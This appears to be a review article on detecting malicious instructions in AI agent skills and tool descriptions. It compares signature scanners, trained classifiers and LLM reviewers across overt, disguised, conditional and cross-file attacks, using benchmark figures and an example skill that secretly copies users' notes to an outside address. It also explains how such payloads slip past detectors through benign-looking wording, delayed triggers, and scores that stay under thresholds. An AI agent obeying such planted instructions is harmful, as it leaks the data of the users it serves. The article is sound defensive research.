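# How well language models detect conditional and multi-step malicious instructions

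## What is reviewed, and what makes an instruction conditional or part of a chain?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It opens files, runs commands, sends messages and reads the results, often for many steps without a person stepping in. Much of the text that guides those steps comes from strangers. A user may install an agent skill, a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads and follows for one kind of task. The agent may also use outside tools, with descriptions written by their makers, and read web pages, emails and documents. Any of these can contain an instruction that benefits its author at the user's expense.

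Companies and researchers have built programs that review text before an agent acts on it. Some match fixed patterns, and others ask a language model to judge the text. A harmful instruction may be explicit about its purpose, take effect only under some condition, or be split across several files, and its form affects how easily a reviewer catches it.

### Why text can attack an agent

Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. A well-built database never executes what a visitor types into a web form, because that text arrives separately from the query. Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this weakness to the way models predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In his example, a recruiter's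 system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. This is prompt injection, and security researchers call it indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the system will later read. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can manipulate it into using privileges the outsider lacks, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness.

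Malicious instructions are harder to detect in a skill than in a CV, because a CV should contain only data, while a skill consists entirely of instructions. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that the usual defences, which separate instructions from data or rank them by authority, therefore help much less with skills. A defence has to tell bad instructions from good ones instead. According to Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, an injected command sits among many legitimate ones and inherits their authority. Tool descriptions carry a similar risk. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a model find and call tools by itself. According to its specification, developers should not trust a description of a tool's behaviour unless it comes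 from a trusted server.

The damage a malicious instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to access. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same skill runs in an isolated sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation modes too. User consent does little to limit the potential damage, because under the skill format one approval at installation covers every action the skill directs in every later session, even after the author changes the skill's contents.

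### What a skill contains and when the agent loads it

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and released it as an open standard that December. According to the Agent Skills *Specification*, a skill is a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. That file opens with a short header with the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, with no restrictions on their format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates and images.

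The agent loads all this in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md. It opens the other files only if the task calls for them. For example, Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its guide to filling in forms in a separate file, which an agent that only has to extract text never reads. When the agent runs a script, only the output reaches the model, not the code, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Agent Skills*.

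The description in a skill's header influences the agent even if nobody activates the skill, so the header deserves as close a reading as the body. An agent may also run code that neither it nor its user has read, which is why Anthropic advises auditing every file in the package, including images. *SkillScreen* (2026), however, scores only the written instructions and leaves behaviour found only in bundled code to other tools. A reviewer also cannot rely on what a skill declares about itself. The header has an optional field for the tools that a skill may use, but Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

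### Three kinds of reviewer

A signature scanner flags text or code that matches fixed patterns. The patterns may be regular expressions (search formulas for strings of characters), YARA rules (a pattern language that malware analysts use) or the digital fingerprints of known malware. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gathered 115,209 signature rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. They treat a match as a lead to investigate, since legitimate software also opens network connections and reads credentials.

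A trained classifier is a small model fitted to labelled examples. It scores how much a text resembles an injection, without writing out any reasoning. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers including Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Classifiers are fast; DeFuse, which Szczepaniak and colleagues built, takes about a millisecond per document.

An LLM reviewer, also called a semantic reviewer, is a general language model prompted to read the instructions and judge whether they are malicious. The judge in *SkillVetBench* (2026) is one example. Products often combine different types of reviewer. Cisco's Skill Scanner uses signatures, code inspection and an optional LLM analysis, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the LLM analysis was on.

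All three read the text before execution and judge what it would do, without observing what it does. In runtime testing, the tester instead runs the skill in a sandbox and records the resulting commands, file changes and network traffic. Li and colleagues point out that inspection can cover only what a skill's contents reveal, which is less than everything those contents might cause across all the requests users could make.

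### One instruction in four forms

For example, a note-taking skill's author might want the agent to copy the user's note to an outside address that the user never chose. The copying is the payload, meaning the harmful action.

In the overt form, the skill contains an explicit instruction to copy the note to that address, and the instruction takes effect as soon as the agent reads it.

In the indirect form, the instruction takes effect just as soon, but the copying is presented as ordinary guidance, such as a routine backup. (Here "indirect" describes the wording, whereas in "indirect prompt injection" it describes the route by which the text arrives.) Schmotz and colleagues built a very similar case, in which a skill for making presentations directs the agent to back up each document to a server. They then varied the agent's security policy. The agent should comply if the policy approves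 such backups, but the same act is a security failure if the policy forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. The skill's wording is identical in both cases, so a reviewer cannot always tell from the text alone whether an instruction is malicious, and one that knows nothing about the user's organisation has to guess. The benchmark from Schmotz and colleagues contains 30 "obvious" injections and 41 "contextual" ones of this sort.

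In the conditional form, the copying waits for a trigger, which might be a date, a kind of task or a later turn in the conversation. Until then the agent handles notes just as it would have done anyway. Szczepaniak and colleagues call this an explosive prompt and write it as a formula:

EP = pattern(jailbreak, condition word, trigger, payload)

The jailbreak is optional persuasive text, such as a claim of authority. The pattern is the sentence structure that holds the parts together. The definition also includes a test of the agent's behaviour. If the agent answers a request with the tool calls t₁, …, tₘ when the document is clean, it must make exactly the same calls when the document contains the conditional instruction. It makes the attacker's calls only at a later step, when the user's message contains the trigger.

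In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give a parallel definition of what they call sleeper attacks, which outlast a single user request. They set U(h) = 1 if the attacker achieves their goal during an interaction h, and 0 otherwise. A sleeper attack has U = 0 in the interaction that plants the text and U = 1 in some later one. In between, the text stays in the conversation history, the agent's memory or a skill. When the trigger is a time or a later turn, the conditional instruction is also delayed. Their definition is the wider of the two because it also covers attacks that corrupt a stored fact so that the agent later relies on a false record. In those attacks, a reviewer would find no waiting instruction.

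In a chain, the harm arises only when several steps, files or packages combine. One part of the notes skill might store an address as a setting, and a separate script might send each note to whatever address the settings contain. Either part could belong to a legitimate skill. The parts may even be in two different skills that share one agent. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-skill interaction. A reviewer that checks one skill at a time never sees the whole of such an attack.

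### Wording, timing and location

"Overt" and "indirect" describe how an author words the payload, "conditional" describes when it takes effect, and "chain" describes where its parts are. These three properties are separate, and a real attack has all of them. The note-copying instruction could be worded as a backup, take effect only on a certain date, and be split across two files. If a reviewer missed it, the miss alone would not show which property was responsible.

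Published categories often mix wording, location and timing. Shen and colleagues test six classes of attack. Explicit injection and implicit poisoning differ in wording, while cross-skill interaction concerns location. A rug pull, in which someone alters the skill after it has passed review, concerns timing, but it differs from a conditional instruction because the harmful text does not yet exist at the time of review. The last two classes, colluding auditors and tampering with the installed copy, concern the approval process rather than the instruction. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts its samples by attack vector, behaviour and insertion strategy, with no category for timing. An average over mixed classes like these cannot show how much a delay lowers a reviewer's detection rate.

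Szczepaniak and colleagues used a cleaner method. They made 896 pairs of instructions with the same goal, surrounding document and environment, differing only in whether the phrasing calls for immediate or delayed action. They attribute any difference in results between the two versions to the delay alone. That is reasonable for an agent, which goes through both turns of the conversation. It holds less well for a reviewer, which reads everything at once, so that the delay is only a difference in wording, in the form of an extra clause.

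Conditional instructions are very common in skills. The specification requires every skill to describe when the agent should use it. The sample file in Li and colleagues' study of skill architecture, a harmless PDF tool, includes a step that applies only if the user asks to merge documents. A reviewer that flagged every "if" and "when" would flag nearly every harmless skill, so it has to judge what the agent is told to do when the condition is met.

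### How studies score a reviewer

Most studies give a reviewer a set of malicious items and a set of benign ones and count its verdicts. The counts below come from a test of Truong-Le and colleagues' complete system on 140 skills. That system uses sandbox evidence in addition to reading, so the counts illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how well reading alone works.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
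|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Benign skills | 5 | 55 | 60 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the reviewer flags, here 68 / 80 (0.85). The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, 5 / 60 (about 0.08). Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, 68 / 73 (0.93). Precision also depends on the share of malicious items in the test set, which is more than half here. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.89.

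Recall means little by itself, since a reviewer that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. On the same 140 skills, the Cisco scanner with its LLM analysis on also reached a recall of 0.85, but it flagged 40 of the 60 benign skills, while the full system flagged five of them.

Many reviewers return a score or a number of alerts instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose the threshold at which an item counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and false positives. Truong-Le and colleagues fixed their thresholds for alert counts on a separate set of skills before the test, which guards against choosing the values that give a tool the best test results. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign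 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A reviewer can have an excellent AUC and still miss many malicious items at its default threshold, so some studies report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

Studies of agents often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts in which an agent carries out the payload. This rate does not directly measure detection, because an agent may ignore an instruction that every reviewer missed or obey one that any reviewer would have flagged.

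## How do signature scanners and LLM reviewers reach a verdict?

A signature scanner needs a specific pattern to match, such as a phrase, a function call or a path that data takes through a program. An LLM reviewer can judge text by its meaning, but its verdict depends on which text it receives and the instructions in its prompt. When a product uses both, the order in which they run limits what they can catch together. Each method has something different to examine in the note-taking skill that copies notes to an outside address.

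### What a signature needs in order to fire

SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, has well-documented rules. Marketplace audit pages such as ClawHub's *Security Vulnerability Scanner* display its results, and NVIDIA runs it on the skills it publishes. The rule set keeps growing. An early README, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, while NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68 in 17. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, reported 71 patterns in September, and by October Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, were using version 2.12.0.

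Many of the patterns are regular expressions, which trigger when the text contains a matching string. SkillSpector has a rule for instructions to send the agent's context to an outside party, and the overt note-copying instruction would trigger it if the attacker used wording that the rule's author had foreseen. The version presented as a routine backup may contain none of the words in the rule. Adding a condition to the overt version may make little difference, because the words of the payload are still in the file.

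A regular expression also cannot distinguish a command from a quotation. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector's static rules over 107 skills, plugins and configuration sets at their firm, Workloft. They read all 276 findings of high or critical severity and judged 269 to be false positives. Some came from skills that quote a well-known injection phrase and tell the agent to ignore it. The firm's own security scripts also triggered rules because they contain the credential patterns they are meant to block. The rules did stop nine of the ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob planted as a test.

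A YARA rule combines several strings with a logical condition, such as at least two of them appearing in the same file, so it is more specific than a single expression. SkillSpector's YARA rules cover known malware, web shells (scripts that give an intruder control of a server), cryptocurrency miners and hacking tools. A few lines of code that post a note to a web address do not resemble any of these.

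Syntax-tree checks apply only to code. A parser turns a script into a tree of its calls, arguments and assignments (an abstract syntax tree), and the check searches that tree for risky operations. SkillSpector looks for eight, including calls that execute a string as code or start another program. Layout and comments don't affect the result. When the payload is an English sentence, the scanner has no code to parse, because the agent writes the command itself at run time.

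Taint tracking follows data from a source, such as a file or an environment variable, to a sink, such as a network request. It reports a finding only if it can trace a path from one to the other. This check is the most likely to catch the chain version of the notes skill, because the skill's script reads notes from files and sends them over the network. SkillSpector rates a flow from a file to the network as high severity. However, the check doesn't identify who owns the destination address, so a legitimate program that syncs notes between a user's devices would produce the same finding.

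*SkillsMetric* (Zhang, 2026) measured how well checks of this kind work without an LLM. A five-stage static pipeline, tested on 2,266 labelled skills, detected 93% of the skills that exfiltrate data but 42% of those that rely on prompt injection. One would expect this gap from tools that need a trace in the code or a familiar phrase to detect an attack.

### How SkillSpector turns findings into a recommendation

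According to NVIDIA's README, SkillSpector adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill includes executable scripts. A score of up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install".

Suppose the chain version of the notes skill triggers the rule for a flow from a file to the network (25 points) and the rule for sending data to an external address (10 points). Because it contains a script, its score is 35 × 1.3 = 45.5, and the verdict is "caution". If the overt version is pure prose and triggers only the rule on transmitting context, it scores 25 and also gets "caution". If no phrase in the backup version matches a rule, it scores 0 and the user sees "safe". NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026), the release notes for an August update, mentions a minimum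 score for high-impact findings, so newer versions may return higher totals than these.

The score is a sum, so two findings raise it by the same amount whether they are parts of one attack or unrelated. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that examining findings separately can hide a malicious workflow whose steps are spread across several files. Harmless skills also accumulate unrelated findings. When Churchill scanned 53 skills with the static rules, 15 were rated "do not install", and almost all of those were official plugins from the agents' own vendors.

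An LLM pass addresses some of this. According to Help Net Security's *SkillSpector*, it stays off until the user configures a model. The model then reads the flagged code in context, drops false positives and writes an explanation. NVIDIA's README gives a precision of about 87% with this pass but describes no test behind the figure. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports lower precision. Averaged over five models, SkillSpector reached 63.3% precision and 88.2% recall. The published rates imply that about half of the test skills were malicious, which raises precision compared with a test set containing fewer malicious skills. Recall ranged from 78.6% with GPT-OSS-120B to 99.1% with GPT-5.4.

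The LLM pass can add findings as well as discard false alarms. The release notes for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.2* list semantic analyzers alongside a "meta-analyzer", and NVIDIA's documentation recommends semantic analysis for mismatches between what a skill claims and what its code appears to do. Sanko and Tian measured the effect on instructions that loosen human oversight, such as instructions to proceed without approval. Turning the LLM on raised SkillSpector's recall from 0.21 to 0.46, so the model must have added findings. Because most of these instructions are not malicious, the figures are weak evidence of recall on attacks. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Sanko and Tian replaced the scanner's prompt with their own definitions of oversight, the same LLM caught 61% of the instructions at a precision of 0.71, while the scanners' precision had stayed below 0.4.

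### The single-prompt verdict

The simplest LLM reviewer gets the whole skill in one prompt and returns one verdict, usually with a score and reasons. *SkillSentry* (2026) gives the example of Skill Vetter, which has an LLM inspect the complete package.

With the notes skill, an LLM reviewer can compare the description in the header with the instructions in the body. A note-taking tool has no evident need to send notes to a stranger, so the overt version should be easy to catch however the author phrases it. For the backup version, the reviewer must judge whether this particular backup is plausible. In the conditional version, it receives the whole instruction, including the part that will lie dormant. In the chain version, it receives both halves if the prompt includes every file, but it must connect the stored address with the script that uses it.

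Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, object that a single overall verdict can miss individual kinds of threat, and that one model gives no independent signal of how uncertain its answer is. They also note that LLM outputs vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most probable next word, so repeating a query can change the answer. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a bug report according to which SkillSpector's LLM analyzers run without sampling controls, so nobody can reproduce a published recommendation. A skill may also contain text meant to steer the model that reviews it, and SkillSpector's prompt includes protections against this.

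### SkillSieve

Hou and Yang's system, SkillSieve, splits the judgement into parts and spends LLM calls only on skills that look suspicious. It has three layers.

Layer 1 gives each skill a score between 0 and 1 without using an LLM. Its weighted formula combines about 60 text patterns, syntax-tree features, checks on the skill's metadata, and surface statistics such as the number of outside links and the density of urgent language. Skills that score below 0.3 pass as safe, and the rest go on to Layer 2.

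In Layer 2 a language model, Kimi 2.5, answers four questions about the skill in parallel. Each prompt contains the skill's full text and the flags from Layer 1, and each answer includes a risk score from 0 to 1.

- Intent alignment (A): do the instructions match the stated purpose?
- Permission justification (B): does that purpose require the access to files, network and programs?
- Covert behaviour (C): do the instructions conceal anything or bypass safety checks?
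- Cross-file consistency (D): do the scripts and commands match what SKILL.md describes?

The combined score is a weighted sum:

R₂ = 0.35A + 0.25B + 0.25C + 0.15D

A skill with R₂ of at least 0.4 goes to Layer 3, and the others pass as safe. Suppose the chain version of the notes skill gets the following scores, invented for illustration. The model clearly detects that the script does something SKILL.md never mentions, but detects little else wrong.

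| Question | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.1050 |
| Permission justification | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.1000 |
| Covert behaviour | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0250 |
| Cross-file consistency | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.1425 |
| R₂ | | | 0.3725 |

The skill passes as safe, although the model rated a problem between the files as almost certain. If it had scored intent alignment at 0.40, the total would have been 0.4075 and the skill would have gone to the jury. No single question can bring the total to the threshold, since even a score of 1 on intent alignment adds only 0.35. Cross-file consistency, the question most relevant to chains, has the smallest weight.

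Summing the scores can also flag harmless skills. Hou and Yang traced about a third of Layer 2's false positives to cryptocurrency skills, which routinely handle private keys and so look somewhat suspicious on many questions. To reduce false alarms, they suggest escalating a skill only when at least one question produces a strong signal. A rule based on the highest score would also send the notes skill in the table to the jury.

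Layer 3 of SkillSieve is a jury of three models from different developers: GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model independently reviews the skill and the evidence from earlier layers, and a unanimous verdict is final. If they disagree, each model receives the others' evidence and votes again. SkillSieve then classifies the skill as malicious if at least two models vote "malicious". If two of the three vote "safe", it still treats the skill as malicious and refers it to a person.

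Hou and Yang tested the pipeline on 390 skills, 55 of them malicious. The counts in this table follow from their published rates.

| After | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (static checks) | 55 | 106 | 0.342 | 1.000 |
| Layer 2 (four questions) | 55 | 28 | 0.663 | 1.000 |
| Layer 3 (jury) | 52 | 5 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

The four questions removed 78 false alarms without clearing any malicious skills. In a separate trial on 52 packages for Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform, Layer 1 flagged 14, partly because its rules mistook timestamps in documentation for time delays and long web addresses for encoded payloads. Layer 2 cleared 13 of the 14.

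The jury cleared another 23 false alarms, but it also cleared three malicious skills. SkillSieve clears a skill at this stage only when all three models vote "safe", so all three models misjudged each of those malicious skills. Choosing models from different developers evidently did not stop them from making the same mistake. The rule for split votes did help, because four skills ended with two votes for "safe" and one for "malicious", and a simple majority vote would have cleared all four, including one that was malicious.

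The perfect recall of Layer 1 deserves less weight than it seems to. Hou and Yang chose the threshold of 0.3 by looking at these same 390 skills, in which the lowest-scoring malicious skill had 0.35. A threshold chosen that way cannot miss anything in the set that produced it. They also describe the benchmark as heavy with skills by the same authors. When they tried a trained classifier in place of the formula, its F1 fell from 0.918 on ordinary held-out skills to 0.671 on skills by authors absent from its training data. The formula might hold up better, but the 390 skills cannot settle that. (Layer 1 also has patterns for conditional triggers and time delays, which were enough to flag Hou and Yang's own conditional samples.)

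### Locate-and-Judge

SkillSieve selects which skills an LLM should read, while Etteib and colleagues built Locate-and-Judge to select which parts of each skill to read. They reason that an injected instruction works only if the agent's model attends to it, so even a small model's attention should show which passages are worth checking.

A parser first cuts the skill into passages along its headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A small model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then reads the whole skill with a prompt about understanding its operational instructions. The prompt never asks whether the skill is malicious, and the system discards whatever the model might answer. It uses only the attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. For token i, the system averages the weights over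 the model's last four layers (L), all attention heads (H) and the token positions that follow the skill text (Q):

Aᵢ = (1 / |L||H||Q|) × Σ a(l, h, q, i)

In the version Etteib and colleagues ran on marketplaces, a passage's score is the sum of Aᵢ over its tokens, which favors longer passages. The five highest-scoring passages, each with a little surrounding text, go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which estimates the probability that each contains a malicious instruction. The system flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

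This should work well for the overt notes skill, because one sentence contains the whole attack. It suits a chain less well, because the stored address and the script that uses it may fall into separate passages, and taking the highest estimate does not combine weak evidence from the two.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the five passages kept by the filter included the injected one in 18 cases, and keeping ten raised that to 20. The highest-scoring passage was the injected one in only four cases, which is unsurprising when nearly every passage in a skill is an instruction. With five passages, the complete system flagged 11 of the 21 skills and raised no false alarms. The same judge flagged 10 when given every passage one by one. The filter therefore did not measurably reduce detection in this test, and most of the misses came from the judge, whose threshold was set to avoid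 false alarms.

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. The judge processed an average of 660 tokens per skill, compared with 1,878 when it was given each skill in full, and the estimated cost fell from $76 to $34. Two team members reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious.

| Confirmed malicious skills | Total | Flagged by Locate-and-Judge | Flagged by full reading |
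|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 49 | 41 | 44 |
| Disguised as ordinary tools | 82 | 68 | 37 |
| All | 131 | 109 | 81 |

The judge thus found more disguised attacks when it read less text. Etteib and colleagues attribute this to pages of harmless documentation, which dilute the signal when the judge reads everything. The result is encouraging, but these counts do not give the recall of either method, because they leave out any attack that both methods missed. Every one of the 131 skills had been flagged by at least one of them (59 by both, 50 by Locate-and-Judge alone and 22 by full reading alone). The gap was narrower on a smaller set with 65 malicious skills, where full reading reached a recall of 0.892 and Locate-and-Judge reached 0.954. SkillSpector caught 13 of those 65 (20%), far below its 88.2% average in *From Instructions to Exploits*. Etteib and colleagues class it among keyword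 and regex scanners, which suggests that they ran it without the LLM pass.

Thirteen of the 22 skills that only full reading caught were installers with a payload on a single encoded line. The parser had not separated that line from the lines around it, so the small model never ranked it separately.

### A filter sets a ceiling for the LLM behind it

When a filter decides what the LLM reads, the recall of the whole system is a product:

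overall recall = share of malicious skills that the filter passes on × share of those that the LLM flags

Overall recall can't exceed the filter's, because the LLM reviews only the skills the filter sends it. If the filter were a static pipeline with Zhang's 42% detection rate for prompt injection, even a flawless LLM would miss 58% of those attacks.

SkillSieve accounts for this by setting Layer 1 to flag generously and leaving the false alarms to later layers. On the full ClawHub archive of 49,592 skills, Layer 1 still sent only 6,871 to the LLM stages, which keeps the average cost below one cent per skill. For the other 86% or so, the verdict rests on patterns and surface statistics alone, and a malicious skill that scores 0.29 in Layer 1 gets no further review.

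Locate-and-Judge has the same limit, but it is less severe because part of every skill reaches the judge. For the encoded installers, Etteib and colleagues suggest a second, full reading of the skills already flagged. That would not recover the 13 that the system missed, because it never flagged them. Catching those would require a full reading of skills that had passed.

A design can avoid the ceiling by letting the LLM add its own findings, as SkillSpector's semantic analyzers do, or by running two detectors side by side. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a scanner that sends a skill to Claude for classification if either of two earlier stages flags it. The forwarded skills include everything either stage caught, so recall at this point is at least that of the better stage, but they also include both stages' false alarms.

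## How do LLM reviewers and signature scanners compare on instructions that take effect at once?

Among attacks that work as soon as an agent uses a skill, LLM reviewers usually catch far more than signature scanners do, but they also often flag more harmless skills. The largest direct comparison uses MalSkillBench, which Guo and colleagues published in June 2026. Some of the same scanners scored very differently in other tests, and in one of those tests an LLM brought no improvement. These results are the baseline for measuring how much detection drops when an attack depends on a condition or is split into several steps.

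### How MalSkillBench verifies its attacks

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, collected 703 from public registries and took the other 27 from existing scanners' test suites.

To generate each skill, the researchers gave a language model a type of attack, examples of real malware or injection text, and a popular harmless skill to imitate. They then installed the result in a sandbox and gave a coding agent an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, they recorded the agent's output and its system calls, the requests through which programs open files, start other programs and use the network. A skill entered the benchmark if the record contained a clear sign of the intended attack, such as a connection to the attacker's address, or if a separate model, GPT-5.4-mini,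 judged with at least 0.7 confidence that the attack had happened. About 86% of the candidates passed.

This procedure favours attacks that act at once. An instruction that waits for a certain date or a later conversation would normally do nothing during a six-minute test, so the procedure would exclude it. Some conditional instructions may remain, because a test request can happen to meet their conditions.

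The evidence for the labels is stronger for code than for prose. Malicious code leaves traces in the system calls, but an instruction that changes what the agent writes leaves none, so the labels for such instructions depend mostly on GPT-5.4-mini's judgement. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the injection and refused to follow it, so the benchmark includes some attacks that a model has already recognised. This may make the benchmark slightly easier for LLM reviewers. Two security researchers examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

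The benign skills are the most downloaded ones on the ClawHub marketplace. Guo and colleagues relied on the marketplace's security screening to classify them as harmless, so a few of the "false positives" below may actually be malicious skills.

### What an LLM adds to a scanner

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on the whole benchmark. This table gives seven of them.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged | False-positive rate |
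|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco with LLM | Rules and GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4-mini | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| Cisco, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Sentry, static mode | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |

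The Cisco and Sentry scanners allow the most direct comparison because the table lists each with and without its LLM. With the LLM on, Sentry's scanner caught 2,750 more malicious skills and raised 389 more false alarms, while Cisco's caught 2,254 more and raised 1,081 more false alarms. The two LLMs, Claude Haiku 4.5 (released in October 2025) and GPT-5.4-mini, are small, inexpensive models from an earlier generation than today's leading models, so the table may understate how well an LLM reviewer could do now.

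Recall and false positives rise together because the same action can serve a legitimate task or an attack. Many legitimate skills install helper programs, run shell commands or request access tokens. Signature rules match only compact, explicit signs of an attack, so they pass most of these skills along with many malicious ones. An LLM reviewer that checks whether an action fits the skill's advertised task catches more attacks, but it may also flag a legitimate skill that needs broad access for reasons not given in its text.

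By contrast, VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged only four benign skills but missed 78% of the malicious ones. Most of the malicious skills it caught came from the in-the-wild subset.

A scanner can reach high recall without an LLM. SkillScan-Security, a rule-based tool, caught 84% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 64% of the benign ones. The classifiers trained to detect prompt injection were even worse at telling the two apart. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 26% of the malicious skills and 31% of the benign ones, and DataSentinel flagged more than 99% of both. According to Guo and colleagues, these tools look for text that resembles a jailbreak, so they flag long skills full of code too readily and miss attacks written as ordinary operating steps.

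### When the payload reads like ordinary guidance

The overall recall figures combine skills with malicious code, skills with malicious instructions, and skills that split the attack between text and script. Malicious instructions are harder to detect than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Recall for Cisco's scanner fell from 96.5% to 83.1% with its LLM and from 46.9% to 18.7% in static mode. Recall for Sentry's full scanner fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but their detailed results contradict this.

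The largest drop was on content manipulation, in which a skill makes the agent put biased or false material into its answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these skills (57 of 159) and Cisco with LLM caught 32.1% (51 of 159). The attack needs no suspicious file access or network connection, only instructions about how the agent writes. Harmless skills also give such instructions when they define a role, a response style or an output goal, so to catch the attack, the reviewer has to notice that the instructions don't serve the advertised task.

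Sentry's scanner caught more than 91% of every type of behaviour, including content manipulation, so an LLM reviewer can detect these attacks. Cisco's scanner missed two thirds of the content manipulation even though it flagged more benign skills than Sentry's, so Sentry's advantage does not come from flagging skills more readily. The two scanners use different models and prompts, and the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

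These results do not isolate the effect of indirect wording, because content manipulation and data theft differ in payload as well as phrasing. MalSkillBench has no matched pairs that present the same payload once in plain words and once in disguise. Its closest comparison is between different ways of inserting an attack. Sentry's static rules caught 28.7% of malicious skills overall, but 5.1% when the attack took up one to three sentences of an otherwise ordinary skill and 8.5% when the whole skill was a cover for the attack.

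*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harmful steps that look like routine work. Of its 91 malicious test cases, 81 add payloads to popular harmless skills and ten come from malicious or unsafe skills on ClawHub. It also includes 50 benign cases that need similarly powerful tools. Some attacks leave behind settings that affect later sessions, so not every case takes effect at once.

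Antivirus engines and rules did poorly on these cases. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious skills, and Cisco's static rules flagged 26. The best third-party scanner, which combined rules with an LLM, flagged 50. Zhuang and colleagues' own reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini prompted to judge whether a skill would cause unsafe behaviour during an ordinary task, flagged 80 of the 91 and only two of the 50 benign skills.

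In this test, the three LLM-based scanners flagged between two and four of the 50 benign skills, while the two rule-based scanners flagged five and seven. Higher recall therefore does not have to mean more false alarms, although 50 benign skills are too few to measure such differences well. The 80 detections probably overstate how well the reviewer would do elsewhere, because the people who designed the attacks also wrote its prompt, using their own analysis of plausible attacks. VirusTotal's zero detections may also be partly due to the test design, because Zhuang and colleagues redirected the attacks to inert addresses for safety, which would have removed any address that antivirus engines already knew.

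### Screening with a yes-or-no question

An LLM reviewer can do well with a much simpler prompt. Schmotz and colleagues showed seven models each skill's instructions and scripts and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether they would recommend it. The models saw clean skills, skills with an injection, and skills with an injection plus a company policy that authorised the injected action. The correct answer in the last case is to accept the skill. This table gives the share of skills each model rejected.

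| Model | Clean | Injected | Injected, but authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 89.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9% | 83.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.9% | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1.5% | 64.7% | 32.4% |

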